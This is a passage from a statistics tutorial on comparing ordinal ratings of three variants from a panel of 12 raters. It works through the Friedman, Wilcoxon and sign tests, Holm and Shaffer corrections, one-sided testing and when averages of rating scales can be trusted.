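| Variants | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The efficiency rises with the number of variants because a ranking of ten items contains more information than a ranking of two.

Taken literally, an efficiency of 0.72 would mean that the Friedman test with 12 raters detects differences no better than ANOVA with fewer than 9. That is probably too pessimistic, because the formula holds for very large panels. Van Elteren and Noether note that the true efficiency is known to be much higher with two variants and few raters, and they think it reasonable to treat their figures as minimums.

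The figures also depend on the shape of the data. For three variants, Van Elteren and Noether's general formula gives an efficiency of 0.75 if scores are spread evenly over a range, but 1.125 if they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. Ranks do better with long tails because a few extreme scores make means unreliable. Ratings from 1 to 5 can't have long tails, so the lower figures are probably more relevant to a rater study.

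In practice, ANOVA and the Friedman test often agree. Demšar reproduces Friedman's 1940 comparison of the two on 56 separate problems. With a cut-off of 0.05, they disagreed on six problems, with ANOVA alone significant in two and the Friedman test alone significant in four.

### Alternatives and their assumptions

Several other tests keep more of the information in the scores, at the price of stronger assumptions.

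**ANOVA on the scores** compares the differences between the variants' means with the variation left after removing each rater's general strictness. It treats the steps of the scale as equal and assumes normally distributed errors. It also assumes sphericity, meaning that the differences between any two variants vary equally from rater to rater. In the running example, the variance of the raters' differences is 0.81 for A and C, 1.24 for A and B, and 1.90 for B and C. With only 12 raters, it is hard to tell whether these variances differ only by chance.

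**ANOVA on ranks** replaces each score with its rank among all 36 scores in the table, then runs an ordinary ANOVA on the ranks. Baguley recommends it over the Friedman test. In Zimmerman and Zumbo's simulations, its power behaved like that of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also takes the sizes of differences into account. Agresti and Pendergast ran simulations with normally distributed data, two or five treatments and 10 to 50 people. In these simulations, ANOVA on ranks performed almost as well as ANOVA on the raw scores and could be much more powerful than the Friedman test.

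These simulations used continuous data, whereas the 36 scores in the running example take only four values, from 2 to 5. Ranking them turns every 2 into 3.5, every 3 into 11.5, every 4 into 23 and every 5 into 33. The method therefore still assigns distances to the steps on the scale, based on how common each score was. It also needs assumptions similar to sphericity.

**The Quade test** ranks the variants within each rater, as the Friedman test does, but gives more weight to raters whose own scores are more spread out. Quade argues in *Using Weighted Rankings in the Analysis of Complete Blocks* (1979) that a clear difference is more likely to reflect the true order than a slight one. In Quade's example with three treatments and seven blocks, the exact p-value is 0.051 with the Friedman test and 0.005 with the Quade test.

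The Quade test assumes that raters differ only in general strictness and that their scores are otherwise equally variable, which is doubtful for ratings. The test would give a rater who uses the whole scale from 1 to 5 more weight than one who stays between 3 and 4, although the first may not be a better judge. Quade warns that the method can be "grossly inefficient" if the blocks with more widely spread scores really are more variable.

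**A permutation test on means** shuffles each rater's actual scores, as in the exact Friedman test, but compares the variants' means instead of their rank sums. A short script at the University of Vermont, *Friedman's test versus randomized repeated measures anova*, runs both kinds of test on the same data. The permutation test assumes only exchangeability, so its p-value is valid even if the steps on the scale are unequal. The choice of means affects only which differences it detects best. In 1979, Quade considered such tests infeasible except for very small tables because they required too much calculation, but this is no longer a problem for 12 raters.

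The running example gives these results:

| Test | F (2 and 22 degrees of freedom) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman, F version | 7.98 | 0.0025 |
| Quade, F version | 7.78 | 0.0028 |
| ANOVA on the scores | 9.23 | 0.0012 |
| ANOVA on ranks | 10.23 | 0.0007 |
| Friedman, exact | – | 0.0049 |
| Permutation test on means, exact | – | 0.0026 |

The Quade test has no advantage here, partly because rater 3, whose scores are among the most widely spread, preferred B to A. The fairest comparison is between the two exact tests, which differ only in whether they use ranks or scores. Using scores instead of ranks roughly halves the p-value.

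(There are also aligned rank tests, which subtract each rater's average and then rank all the results together. In simulations by O'Gorman (2001), in *A comparison of the F-test, Friedman's test, and several aligned rank tests*, the Friedman test had low power compared with them when there were six treatments or fewer.)

The exact Friedman test is a sound default for medians on a five-point scale. If the team summarises each rater's scores by their mean, which is often better with nine or more prompts, the permutation test on means is more natural. The team must choose before it sees the scores.

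### When scores are missing

The Friedman test needs a complete table. If a rater has no usable scores for one variant, the simplest solution is to leave that rater out.

With 12 raters, losing two or three this way removes a sixth or a quarter of the panel. The Skillings-Mack test, an extension of the Friedman test, can use incomplete rows. Rublík's *On Testing Hypotheses in the Generalized Skillings-Mack Random Blocks Setting* studies related tests for designs in which some treatments are missing from some blocks. But none of these tests can correct the bias that arises when ratings are missing because of a variant's quality, such as when raters skip B's posters because they are unreadable.

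The Durbin test is for ratings that the team plans to leave out. If there are four variants but each rater has time for only three, the team can leave out each variant for a different three of the 12 raters. Nine raters then score each variant, and six score both variants in any pair. The Durbin test requires this number to be the same for every pair. When every rater scores every variant, it becomes the Friedman test.

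This design is about 83% as efficient per score as a complete one, according to van Elteren and Noether's large-sample formula for the rank test. It is useful when sessions would otherwise be too long, but a complete design is better if the raters can manage it.

### What a significant result leaves open

The exact p-value of 0.0049 is good evidence that raters like these tend to rank some of the three variants higher than others. It does not show which variants differ. A might be better than both B and C, or only better than C. Pairwise tests are needed to find out, although Eisinga and colleagues point out that the overall test can be significant even when no single pair is.

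The result also doesn't show how many rating points separate the variants, or whether the raters are divided. If six raters ranked the variants A, B, C and the other six ranked them C, B, A, all the rank sums would be 24 and $Q$ would be 0. The test would give the same result if all 12 raters found the variants equally good and ranked them at random, and their rankings happened to balance exactly.

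The result also doesn't extend to other briefs. The team can check that by running the test again with the nine briefs as rows. A ranks first on seven briefs and second on two, and the rank sums are 25 for A, 18 for B and 11 for C. There are no ties, and $Q$ is 98 / 9 = 10.89. This result is also significant, since the University of York's table gives an exact 1% cut-off of 9.556 for nine rows.

B's rank sum on the briefs is 18, the value expected by chance, so this result comes entirely from the difference between A and C.

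## Which variants differ from which?

The Friedman result for the running example was significant, so the team can use post-hoc tests to compare the variants in pairs: A and B, A and C, and B and C.

Some post-hoc tests use the ranks from the Friedman table, which depend on all three variants. Others use only the scores for the two variants being compared, so the two kinds of test can give different results for the same pair.

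### Comparing mean ranks

The mean-ranks test, also called the Nemenyi test, divides each rank sum by the number of raters. The rank sums of 32, 22.5 and 17.5 become mean ranks of 2.67 for A, 1.88 for B and 1.46 for C. Two variants differ significantly if their mean ranks are at least one critical difference apart. Demšar gives the formula:

$$CD = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6n}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of variants, $n$ is the number of raters, and $q$ comes from a table. For three variants and a cut-off of 0.05, $q$ is 2.343, which already allows for the three comparisons. The critical difference is 2.343 × √(12/72) = 0.96.

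| Pair | Difference in mean rank | At least 0.96? |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1.21 | Yes |
| A and B | 0.79 | No |
| B and C | 0.42 | No |

The formula assumes that no rater gives two variants the same score, but five raters did. Adjusting for their ties lowers the critical difference to 0.91, which doesn't change the conclusions about which variants differ.

Only A and C differ significantly, and the data are not sufficient to reach a conclusion about B. B cannot be equal to both A and C, since A and C are not equally good. Demšar reaches the same conclusion about the one in the middle in a similar case.

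### How the other variants can change the verdict

When a post-hoc test uses mean ranks to decide whether people prefer A to B, the result depends on the other variants in the study as well as on A and B. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) argue in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* that researchers should stop using the test for this reason.

In their first example, Benavoli and colleagues compare the accuracy of two classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, on 20 data sets. A scores 50 and B scores 80 on ten of them, and the scores are reversed on the other ten. Tests that compare the two directly give a p-value of 1, the strongest possible result in favour of no difference. The researchers then add three more classifiers. Where B wins, all three rank between B and A, so B is four ranks ahead. Where A wins, none of them ranks in between, so A is only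 one rank ahead. The mean ranks are now 3.5 for B and 2 for A, where higher is better, and the difference is significant under the mean-ranks test.

A reviewer of their paper pointed out that this can easily happen when researchers test a new system, several weaker versions of it and an older competing system, as many studies of image generators do. Suppose 12 raters compare a full system, two versions with a component removed, and a baseline. Eight raters rank the full system first, its weaker versions next and the baseline last. The other four rank the baseline first, followed by the full system and its weaker versions.

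Eight raters rank the full system three places above the baseline and four rank it one place below, so its mean rank is 20/12 = 1.67 places better. This is significant, since the critical difference for four variants is 1.35. But a split at least as uneven as eight to four would occur 39% of the time if raters had no preference between the two. The difference in mean rank is significant only because the eight raters placed the two weaker versions between the full system and the baseline, which widened the gap.

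Extra variants can also hide a real difference. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, classifier B is better than classifier A by 1.5 standard deviations, and three other classifiers are far better than both. With 20 data sets, the sign test, which only counts wins, has a power of 0.94, while the mean-ranks test has a power of 0.046. A and B nearly always take the bottom two places, so they can differ by only one rank, just as they would if they were compared alone. But the threshold for a significant difference is more than twice as high for five classifiers as for two, because the term under the square root in its formula is five times as large.

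These examples are extreme, but the problem also occurs with real data. Benavoli and colleagues compared seven classifiers on 54 data sets. They took one pair and added every possible choice of two others. The difference between the original pair was significant in seven of the ten resulting groups. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives that pair a p-value of 0.0002 regardless of which other classifiers are included.

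### The case for rank sums

Rank-sum tests have the advantage of using the same ranks as the Friedman test and assuming nothing about the distances between scores. In a comparison of variants A and B, the rank of a third variant, C, can also add information, because a rater who places C between A and B probably sees a larger difference than one who ranks A and B next to each other.

Rank-sum tests also use the same threshold for every pair, so a larger difference in rank sums is never less significant than a smaller one. Eisinga and colleagues note that a larger difference can be less significant in tests that estimate the variation separately for each pair.

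Eisinga and colleagues also derived a formula for exact p-values. Their comparison of exact and approximate thresholds suggests that the approximate threshold based on $q$ tends to be slightly too low when raters outnumber variants, as they usually do. In R, a free statistics program, the function described in PMCMRplus' *Exact All-Pairs Comparisons Test for Unreplicated Blocked Data* calculates the exact values.

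The formula assumes untied ranks, so the difference between two rank sums should be a whole number. When ties put the difference halfway between two whole numbers, Eisinga and colleagues suggest averaging the p-values for those two numbers. In the running example, averaging gives a p-value of 0.003 for A and C, whose rank sums differ by 14.5, and 0.067 for A and B, whose rank sums differ by 9.5. The rank sums of B and C differ by 5, which gives a p-value of 0.36.

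A program can instead shuffle each rater's own ranks, including the ties, as in the exact Friedman test. Allowing for the ties lowers the p-values to 0.001, 0.045 and 0.31. Shuffling is the better method here because five of the 12 raters gave tied ranks.

The exact formula can also combine raters who ranked different numbers of variants, which suits studies where the team planned for some raters to rank fewer. In one example from Eisinga and colleagues, a study compared 12 methods on ten data sets, but two methods had no result on one data set. The p-value for one pair of methods was 0.016 without that data set and 0.003 with it.

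The main objection remains that the exact p-values assume every ordering of all the variants is equally likely, but the team usually runs post-hoc tests because the Friedman test has just rejected that assumption. A test that uses only A and B is better for finding out whether people prefer A to B.

### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, step by step

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether the differences in favour of one variant are more numerous or larger than those in favour of the other. For A and B, each difference is a rater's score for A minus that rater's score for B. Two raters gave equal scores, and the usual method drops them, then ranks the remaining ten differences by size, ignoring signs. Six differences have a size of 1 and share ranks 1 to 6, so each gets the average, 3.5. Four have a size of 2 and share ranks 7 to 10, so each gets 8.5.

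| Raters | A minus B | Rank of each difference | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 8, 9 | +2 | 8.5 | 34 |
| 1, 7, 11, 12 | +1 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 3, 6 | −1 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 2, 10 | 0 | dropped | – |

The positive ranks add up to 48 and the negative ones to 7. If each rater's scores for A and B were interchangeable, every difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Ten differences can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of signs, and the p-value depends on how many of them give a negative sum of 7 or less:

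- No negative differences, for a sum of 0: 1 pattern
- One negative difference of size 1, for a sum of 3.5: 6 patterns
- Two negative differences of size 1, for a sum of 7: 15 patterns

A single negative difference of size 2 already gives 8.5, so there are 22 patterns in total, a share of 22/1,024 = 0.021. An equally lopsided result in favour of B would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided p-value is twice that share, 0.043.

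The same method gives 0.002 for A and C, where all ten non-zero differences favour A. It gives 0.186 for B and C.

Many programs switch to a normal approximation when some differences are tied. For A and B, this approximation gives 0.031, or 0.036 with the usual continuity correction. Both values are too low, so a team with a dozen raters should check that its software calculates the exact value.

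The sign test is simpler still, because it ignores the sizes of the differences. Eight raters scored A higher than B and two scored B higher. If each rater were equally likely to favor either variant, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would have a probability of 112/1,024 = 0.11. The signed-rank test gives a lower p-value because both raters who preferred B did so by one point, while half of those who preferred A did so by two.

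### What to do with raters who see no difference

Raters 2 and 10 gave A and B the same score. Dropping them is questionable, because a tie is mild evidence that A and B don't differ.

The statistician John Pratt proposed an alternative in 1959, which ranks the zeros with the other differences and then drops them. For A and B, the two zeros take ranks 1 and 2, the differences of size 1 get 5.5 each, and those of size 2 get 10.5. The negative sum is 11. Twenty-six patterns of signs give a sum of 11 or less, now including those with a single negative difference of size 2. The p-value is 52/1,024 = 0.051.

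Whether the result is significant at the 0.05 level depends on how the test treats the two raters who had no preference. If their zero differences are dropped before ranking, a two-point difference counts 2.4 times as much as a one-point difference. Pratt's method drops the zeros after ranking, and a two-point difference then counts 1.9 times as much, which is closer to the actual ratio of 2.

Demšar recommends a third method, which splits the ranks of the zeros evenly between the two sides. The smaller sum is then 12.5, just within the cut-off of 13 that standard tables give for 12 pairs. Demšar also splits ties evenly in the sign test, because they support the null hypothesis. A then has nine wins out of 12, one short of the ten it needs.

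All of these methods are defensible, but a team that tries several and reports only the lowest p-value will get too many false positives. Having fewer zero differences helps more than choosing carefully among the methods. Demšar advises against rounding differences before the test, because the resulting ties reduce its power. Summarising each rater's scores by medians instead of means has a similar effect to rounding.

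### Are the differences comparable?

A more basic objection to using the signed-rank test for ratings is that it ranks differences between scores, so it treats a drop from 5 to 3 as equal to a drop from 4 to 2. Ordinal data don't guarantee that these drops are equal. On the scale for match to the brief, for example, the step from 3 to 2 is more serious than the step from 5 to 4.

In the running example, suppose the step from 2 to 3 is really three times as large as the others. Replacing every 2 with a 0 to reflect this keeps all the scores in the same order but lowers the p-value for A and B from 0.043 to 0.031. If the step from 4 to 5 is three times as large instead, the p-value is 0.13.

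The p-value is still valid in each case, as with the permutation test on means. Unequal steps affect only which differences the test detects well. The team must therefore choose the scale before seeing the data, and it can't treat 0.043 as a precise measure of the evidence.

A team that doesn't want to assume anything about the steps can use the sign test, which gives the same result for any spacing but has less power. Kornbrot's *The rank difference test* (1990) proposes a compromise for ordinal data. It ranks all 24 scores for the two variants together, then applies the signed-rank test to the differences between those ranks. The result for A and B is 0.047, and it doesn't change if someone stretches part of the scale. But, as in ANOVA on ranks, the distances between scores depend on how common each score was. Klamer's R package *rankdifferencetest* (2025) runs this test.

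Another option is ordinal regression, which estimates the steps between scores from the data instead of assuming they are equal. The model must also account for the correlation among each rater's scores, and 12 raters provide little information for estimating that many parameters.

The running example gives these p-values before any correction for the number of comparisons:

| Test | A and C | A and B | B and C |
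|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 0.002 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Signed-rank, zeros dropped | 0.002 | 0.043 | 0.19 |
| Signed-rank, Pratt's method | 0.002 | 0.051 | 0.24 |
| Rank difference test | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.12 |
| Rank sums, exact formula | 0.003 | 0.067 | 0.36 |
| Rank sums, shuffled with ties | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.31 |

Every test finds a difference between A and C, and none finds one between B and C. The results differ only for A and B, where all but the sign test give a p-value fairly close to 0.05. The exact signed-rank test is a reasonable default for ratings on a well-labelled scale, but the sign test is better if the scale's steps are clearly unequal.

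### Correcting for several comparisons

If three variants are equally good and the team tests every pair with a cut-off of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive can be as high as 15%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests.

The Holm correction gives the same protection and is never less powerful. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and, with three tests, multiplies the smallest by three, the next by two and the largest by one. Any adjusted value lower than the one before it is raised to match. The multiplier can shrink because, if the first difference is real, only two tests remain that could give a false positive.

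| Pair | Signed-rank p-value | Bonferroni | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| A and B | 0.043 | 0.129 | 0.086 |
| B and C | 0.186 | 0.557 | 0.186 |

A's lead over C remains significant after the Holm correction, but its lead over B does not. The same is true for the other five tests in the earlier table, since doubling any of their p-values for A versus B gives at least 0.09.

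In *EasyFashion*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 30 people each try five ways of describing a garment to an AI design system, such as text alone or a reference image with text. Each person used the five in random order and rated them on seven-point scales, where 1 was best. Qu and colleagues then followed the usual sequence of a Friedman test and pairwise comparisons with a Holm correction. A reference image with text had the best median for usability (1.67) and for ease of use (2.00).

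Five conditions make ten pairs, so Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value on each scale by 10. The paper's description of the analysis specifies the correction but not the pairwise test. Readers need to know both, because with a rank-sum test the comparison of any two conditions would depend on the other three.

*An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) recommends a method by Juliet Shaffer that goes further than Holm's. If A and C really differ, B can't be equal to both. At most one of the two remaining null hypotheses can then be true, so the second multiplier is one instead of two. In the paper's example with five classifiers and ten pairs, the Bonferroni-style correction found four significant differences, Holm's method five and Shaffer's six. A more complex method based on the same logic found eight.

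With Shaffer's method, the p-value for A and B stays at 0.043, which is significant. Its logic works for averages but can fail for preferences. Suppose half of all raters rank B first, A second and C third, while the other half rank A first, C second and B third. Raters are evenly split between A and B, and between B and C, yet everyone prefers A to C. This makes Shaffer's method unsafe with the sign test. With the signed-rank test, it relies on the differences being spread symmetrically around their centre, which a dozen ratings can't confirm. Holm is safer for a small panel.

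Some tests don't use a correction. One is Conover's test, a rank-sum test that researchers run only after a significant Friedman test. It gives a p-value of about 0.017 for A and B. Its threshold becomes easier to pass as the overall result gets stronger, so its true rate of false positives is usually unknown. According to Eisinga and colleagues, Conover and Iman called it "merely a convenient yardstick" for separating some treatments from others.

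### Making fewer comparisons

The team often doesn't need to compare every pair. If it only wants to know whether the full system, A, beats each alternative, it can compare A with B and A with C, and skip the comparison between B and C. Demšar recommends this when a study aims to test a new method against existing ones.

With two tests instead of three, the Holm correction doubles the p-value for A and C and leaves the one for A and B unchanged. The adjusted p-values are 0.004 and 0.043, so both of A's leads are significant. Running fewer tests helps more when there are more variants, since comparing one variant with five others takes five tests, while comparing all six with each other takes 15.

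The team must choose these comparisons before it sees the scores. Otherwise it could pick the top-scoring variant as the reference, which in effect means it has looked at every pair. García and Herrera warn that repeating the analysis with a different reference variant each time also loses control of the error rate.

A's lead over B is therefore borderline. With the same ratings, it is significant if the team planned only two comparisons but not if it planned three. Calling the lead established in the first case or absent in the second would be misleading.

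### Counting the criteria as well

Three variants form three pairs, and comparing each pair on three criteria takes nine tests. If the team will announce any significant difference it finds, all nine belong in one Holm correction. The p-value of 0.002 for A and C would still be significant when multiplied by nine, at 0.018. A p-value of 0.043 would usually not be significant after the correction.

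A team can avoid most of this problem by naming one main criterion in advance. It then corrects for the three pairs on that criterion and treats results on the other criteria as ideas to test later. The team doesn't need to correct across criteria if it will act only when A wins on all of them, because a false positive on one criterion can't mislead it by itself. However, this requirement makes the study less likely to succeed.

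### The lowest p-value a small panel can reach

An exact signed-rank test or sign test can't give an arbitrarily small p-value. If $m$ raters have a preference and all of them prefer the same variant, the two-sided p-value is

$$\frac{2}{2^m}$$

because only two of the $2^m$ patterns of signs are that one-sided. This limits how many comparisons a study can afford:

| Raters with a preference | Lowest possible p-value | Most comparisons with Bonferroni |
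|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.063 | none |
| 6 | 0.031 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 25 |

Four variants make six pairs. After a Bonferroni correction for six comparisons, a pair can differ significantly only if at least eight raters prefer one variant or the other, and with exactly eight, they must all agree. A single dissenter at least doubles the p-value. Holm's correction is no more lenient for the smallest p-value, because it also multiplies that value by six.

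Tied raters don't count towards $m$, so a panel of 12 can fall below the limit if five people see no difference between two similar variants. In the running example, ten raters have a preference between A and C, and all ten prefer A, so the p-value of 0.002 is the lowest possible with ten raters.

### One-sided tests

A one-sided test checks for a difference in only one direction, so it doesn't double the share of sign patterns. Its p-value for A and B is 0.021 instead of 0.043. After the Holm correction, the p-value would be 0.043 instead of 0.086, making A's lead over B significant.

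A one-sided test is legitimate only if the team chose the direction before seeing any scores and would treat a large lead in the opposite direction as no finding. Few teams could ignore evidence that removing a component improved their system.

In *UI REMIX*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026) had 24 people design app screens with two systems: a chat-based design tool, and one that could also find real app screens and reuse parts of them. After using each system, participants rated it on nine statements, from 1 to 7. The researchers explain that they used one-sided signed-rank tests because the second system consistently had the higher mean score.

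Choosing the direction this way can double the rate of false positives. If two systems are equally good, one will still usually have a higher mean by chance. A one-sided test in that direction is significant whenever the two-sided p-value would be 0.10 or lower, which can happen up to 10% of the time instead of 5%.

Readers can convert the published one-sided p-values to two-sided ones by doubling them. Five of the nine statements had significant results after a Bonferroni correction. After doubling, the p-value for helping people improve their designs step by step rises from 0.04 to about 0.08 and is no longer significant. The p-value for supporting people's design goals rises from 0.02 to about 0.04 and is barely significant. The other three were 0.01 or lower, so they remain significant. They include the result for exploring alternative designs, where the mean ratings were 6.58 and 4.17.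 Wang and colleagues did use two-sided tests when two design experts rated the finished screens, and found no significant difference between the systems.

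## When can a difference in average rating be trusted?

In the running example, A's average rating is 0.83 points higher than B's. There are two reasons to doubt this lead. First, an average treats all the steps on the scale as equal, so it may not mean much for ordinal data. Second, a different group of 12 raters might have produced a much smaller lead. Recruiting more raters helps only with the second problem.

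### A hidden judgement cut into five slices

Critics of averages usually start from a model of how people rate. Each rater forms a judgement that can fall anywhere on a continuous scale. Four cut-points divide that scale into five slices, and the rater gives the score that belongs to the slice. In the most common version, called ordered probit, judgements follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

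$$P(\text{score} \le k) = \Phi\left(\frac{\tau_k-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\tau_k$ is the cut-point between scores $k$ and $k+1$, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value.

Suppose the cut-points are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and four invented variants get these judgements:

| Variant | Mean judgement | Spread of judgements (σ) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
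| W | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.48 |
| X | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.97 |
| Y | 5.0 | 2.0 | 4.23 |
| Z | 5.6 | 2.0 | 4.48 |

People judge W and X equally good on average, but X's average rating is half a point lower. Opinions of X vary more, and a rater who thinks X is superb can't give it more than a 5, while a rater who dislikes it can go down to 1. On average, people judge Y better than W, but Y's average rating is lower. They judge Z better than Y, but Z's average rating only equals W's.

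*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) demonstrates all three errors: false alarms (W and X), reversed orders (W and Y) and misses (W and Z). They occur because the average rating depends on the spread of the hidden judgements as well as their mean, as a graph in the paper shows.

Reversals also occur in real data. The teaching slides *Ordinal Models* compare online ratings of two films. A t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages, put one film significantly ahead, by 0.14 standard deviations. An ordered probit model that allowed for different spreads put the same film significantly behind, by 0.20. The slides describe this example as cherry-picked, so it doesn't show that reversals are common.

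Liddell and Kruschke also found that averaging several ordinal ratings does not solve the problem. Replacing each rater's median with the mean of nine scores therefore makes better use of the data but can still lead to these errors.

Unequal steps can't by themselves reverse the order of two variants. If judgements of both variants have the same spread, and raters use the same cut-points for both, the variant with the higher mean judgement also has the higher expected rating, wherever the cut-points are. Unequal steps distort only the size of the lead, but this matters when a team compares leads. If A leads by 0.3 points on easy briefs and 0.8 on hard ones, the removed component may help more with hard briefs, or both variants may be close to the top of the scale on the easy ones.

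### The case for averages

Defenders of averages cite simulations from as early as the 1930s in which t-tests and ANOVA usually gave about the intended rate of false positives, even when the data were far from normal.

More recent simulations use rating scales. In *Five-Point Likert Items*, de Winter and Dodou drew pairs of samples from 14 distributions of five-point answers and compared the t-test with the equivalent rank test for separate groups. The two tests had the same power for most pairs, but the rank test had more power when one sample came from a skewed or sharply peaked distribution.

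*Power Properties of Ordinal Regression Models for Likert Type Data* reports that the t-test had more power than the rank test in every case simulated, with 10 or 30 people per group. An ordered probit model did best, but the data were simulated from such a model. *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales* also favours tests on averages. It estimates that a sample about 25% larger would make up for the modest loss of power from using a rating scale instead of a continuous measure.

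Another reply is that ordinal models make doubtful assumptions of their own. *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) argues this for factor analysis, a method for finding common causes behind the answers to many questions. The size of a difference between W and X depends on the assumption that the hidden judgements are normally distributed, and nobody can observe whether they are.

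The two sides mostly address different questions. The simulations usually test whether a method works for the numbers that raters wrote down, while Liddell and Kruschke ask whether those numbers reflect the average hidden judgement. A t-test can correctly detect the half-point difference between W and X in the ratings, but its result will be wrong about the judgements.

Averages are therefore fairly safe for deciding which variant is better when the spreads are similar and few scores are at the ends of the scale. They are also safe if the team values every step on the scale equally. The criticism is strongest when one variant divides opinion, when many scores are 5s, or when the conclusion depends on the exact size of a lead.

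### A check that anyone can make

A team can check whether the order of two averages depends on how it numbers the scale. For each score, it counts how many raters gave that score or a lower one:

| Number of raters who gave | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 or lower | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 or lower | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 or lower | 7 | 10 | 12 |

A's count is never higher than B's, so A has the higher average under every numbering in which better scores get higher numbers. The reason is that each step on the scale contributes to A's lead in proportion to the difference between the two counts. If $s_{23}$ is the size of the step from 2 to 3, and so on, then

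$$\text{mean of A} - \text{mean of B} = \frac{3\,s_{23} + 4\,s_{34} + 3\,s_{45}}{12}$$

With equal steps, the lead is 10/12 = 0.83. Other positive step sizes would change the lead but can't make it negative. B passes the same check against C.

Now suppose seven raters give one variant a 4 and five give it a 2, while all 12 give another variant a 3. The first variant has more low scores but also more high ones, so the cumulative counts cross. Its average is 3.17, which is higher than the second variant's 3. But if a 2 is really worth 1.5, the first variant's average is only 2.96, which is lower than 3.

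The order flips if a 2 is worth less than 1.6. On the scale for match to the brief, a 2 means that an essential detail is wrong, which many teams would value at less than 1.6. They should decide how bad such an error is instead of simply using the numbers printed on the form.

Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend checking for this pattern, which statisticians call stochastic dominance, before comparing averages. They point out that rank tests don't avoid the problem. *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* similarly argues that when some outcomes get better and others get worse, any method of choosing a winner involves weighing the improvements against the declines. The sign test, for example, would count the seven 4s as seven wins and the five 2s as five losses, however bad a 2 is.

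The order of two averages can be hard to reverse even when one group gives more of both the lowest and the highest ratings. In an invented example from Schnuerch and colleagues, 100 Marines and 100 college students rate how often they feel sad, from "never" (1) to "always" (5). The students average 3.62 and the Marines 2.75, but more Marines choose both "never" (40 versus 5) and "always" (30 versus 20). Reversing the order would require counting "always" as more than 13.7 instead of 5, with the other values unchanged. The averages still don't show how many Marines gave extreme answers.

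A crossing can also reveal two groups with different views. Schnuerch and colleagues analysed a March 2020 survey in which more than 11,000 Americans rated how Donald Trump and their state officials were responding to the coronavirus. Trump received more "excellent" ratings (24% versus 21%) and many more "poor" ones (32% versus 8%). Within each party, the counts did not cross. Republicans rated Trump higher than state officials, and Democrats rated him lower. If the counts for two poster variants cross, the team could check whether, for example, the designers on the panel prefer one and everyone else prefers the other.

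The check works for a within-rater design because the average of the raters' differences equals the difference between the two averages. But it describes only the 12 raters in the table. If one more rater gave A a 1, A would fail against B. Schnuerch and colleagues provide a test of whether the pattern holds in the wider population, but it is for separate groups of people, so it doesn't suit this design.

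### How precise is the lead?

The paired t-test and its confidence interval use only the 12 differences between each rater's scores for A and B. With mean difference $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s_d$, the 95% interval is

$$\bar d \pm t^{*}\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.83 \pm 2.20 \times \frac{1.11}{\sqrt{12}} = 0.83 \pm 0.71$$

The multiplier $t^{*}$ is 2.20 here, compared with 1.96 for a very large panel, to allow for the uncertainty in $s_d$.

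| Pair | Mean difference | 95% interval | p-value before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1.42 | 0.84 to 1.99 | 0.0002 |
| A and B | 0.83 | 0.13 to 1.54 | 0.025 |
| B and C | 0.58 | −0.29 to 1.46 | 0.17 |

A's lead over B could be so small that few users would notice it, or as large as a point and a half. A's lead over C is much more certain, since even the low end of its interval is more than half a point.

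If the team planned to compare all three pairs, the Holm correction doubles the p-value for A and B to 0.0503, just above the cut-off. Widening all three intervals with a Bonferroni correction gives −0.07 to 1.74 for this pair. A's lead over B is borderline, as it is with the signed-rank test.

When the same raters score both variants, the interval to check is the one for the difference between them. A common mistake is to check whether the variants' separate intervals overlap. A's interval runs from 3.92 to 4.75 and B's from 2.81 to 4.19, so they overlap even though the interval for the difference excludes zero.

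The spacing of the scale affects precision even when it can't change which variant has the higher average. If the step from 4 to 5 is three times as large as the others, A's lead over B grows from 0.83 to 1.33 units, but the p-value rises from 0.025 to 0.083. The larger step also widens the gap between the scores of raters 3 and 6, who each gave B a 5 and A a 4.

The interval from 0.13 to 1.54 applies to other raters scoring the same nine briefs. An interval calculated from the nine differences between the variants' average scores on each brief runs from 0.31 to 1.25, and applies to the same 12 raters scoring similar briefs. Neither interval accounts for changing both the raters and the briefs.

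### When is a t-test good enough?

The paired t-test assumes that the differences between each rater's two scores are normally distributed. Differences between ratings from 1 to 5 never are, but the test is robust to moderate departures from normality. In simulations with paired five-point answers, its false positive rate stayed close to the intended level. It also had more power than Pratt's version of the signed-rank test when the paired scores were only weakly correlated, as they are for A and B.

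With 12 raters, the t-test is reasonable if the differences take several values, are roughly symmetrical, and don't depend on one extreme rater. Averaging each rater's nine scores helps because the mean produces more distinct values than the median.

A permutation test of the average difference is a useful check on the t-test. Of the 1,024 ways to assign signs to the ten non-zero differences, 52 give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.051, about twice the t-test's 0.025. The t-test treats the differences as continuous, but they are all whole numbers, so the team should not put much weight on a result that is only just significant.

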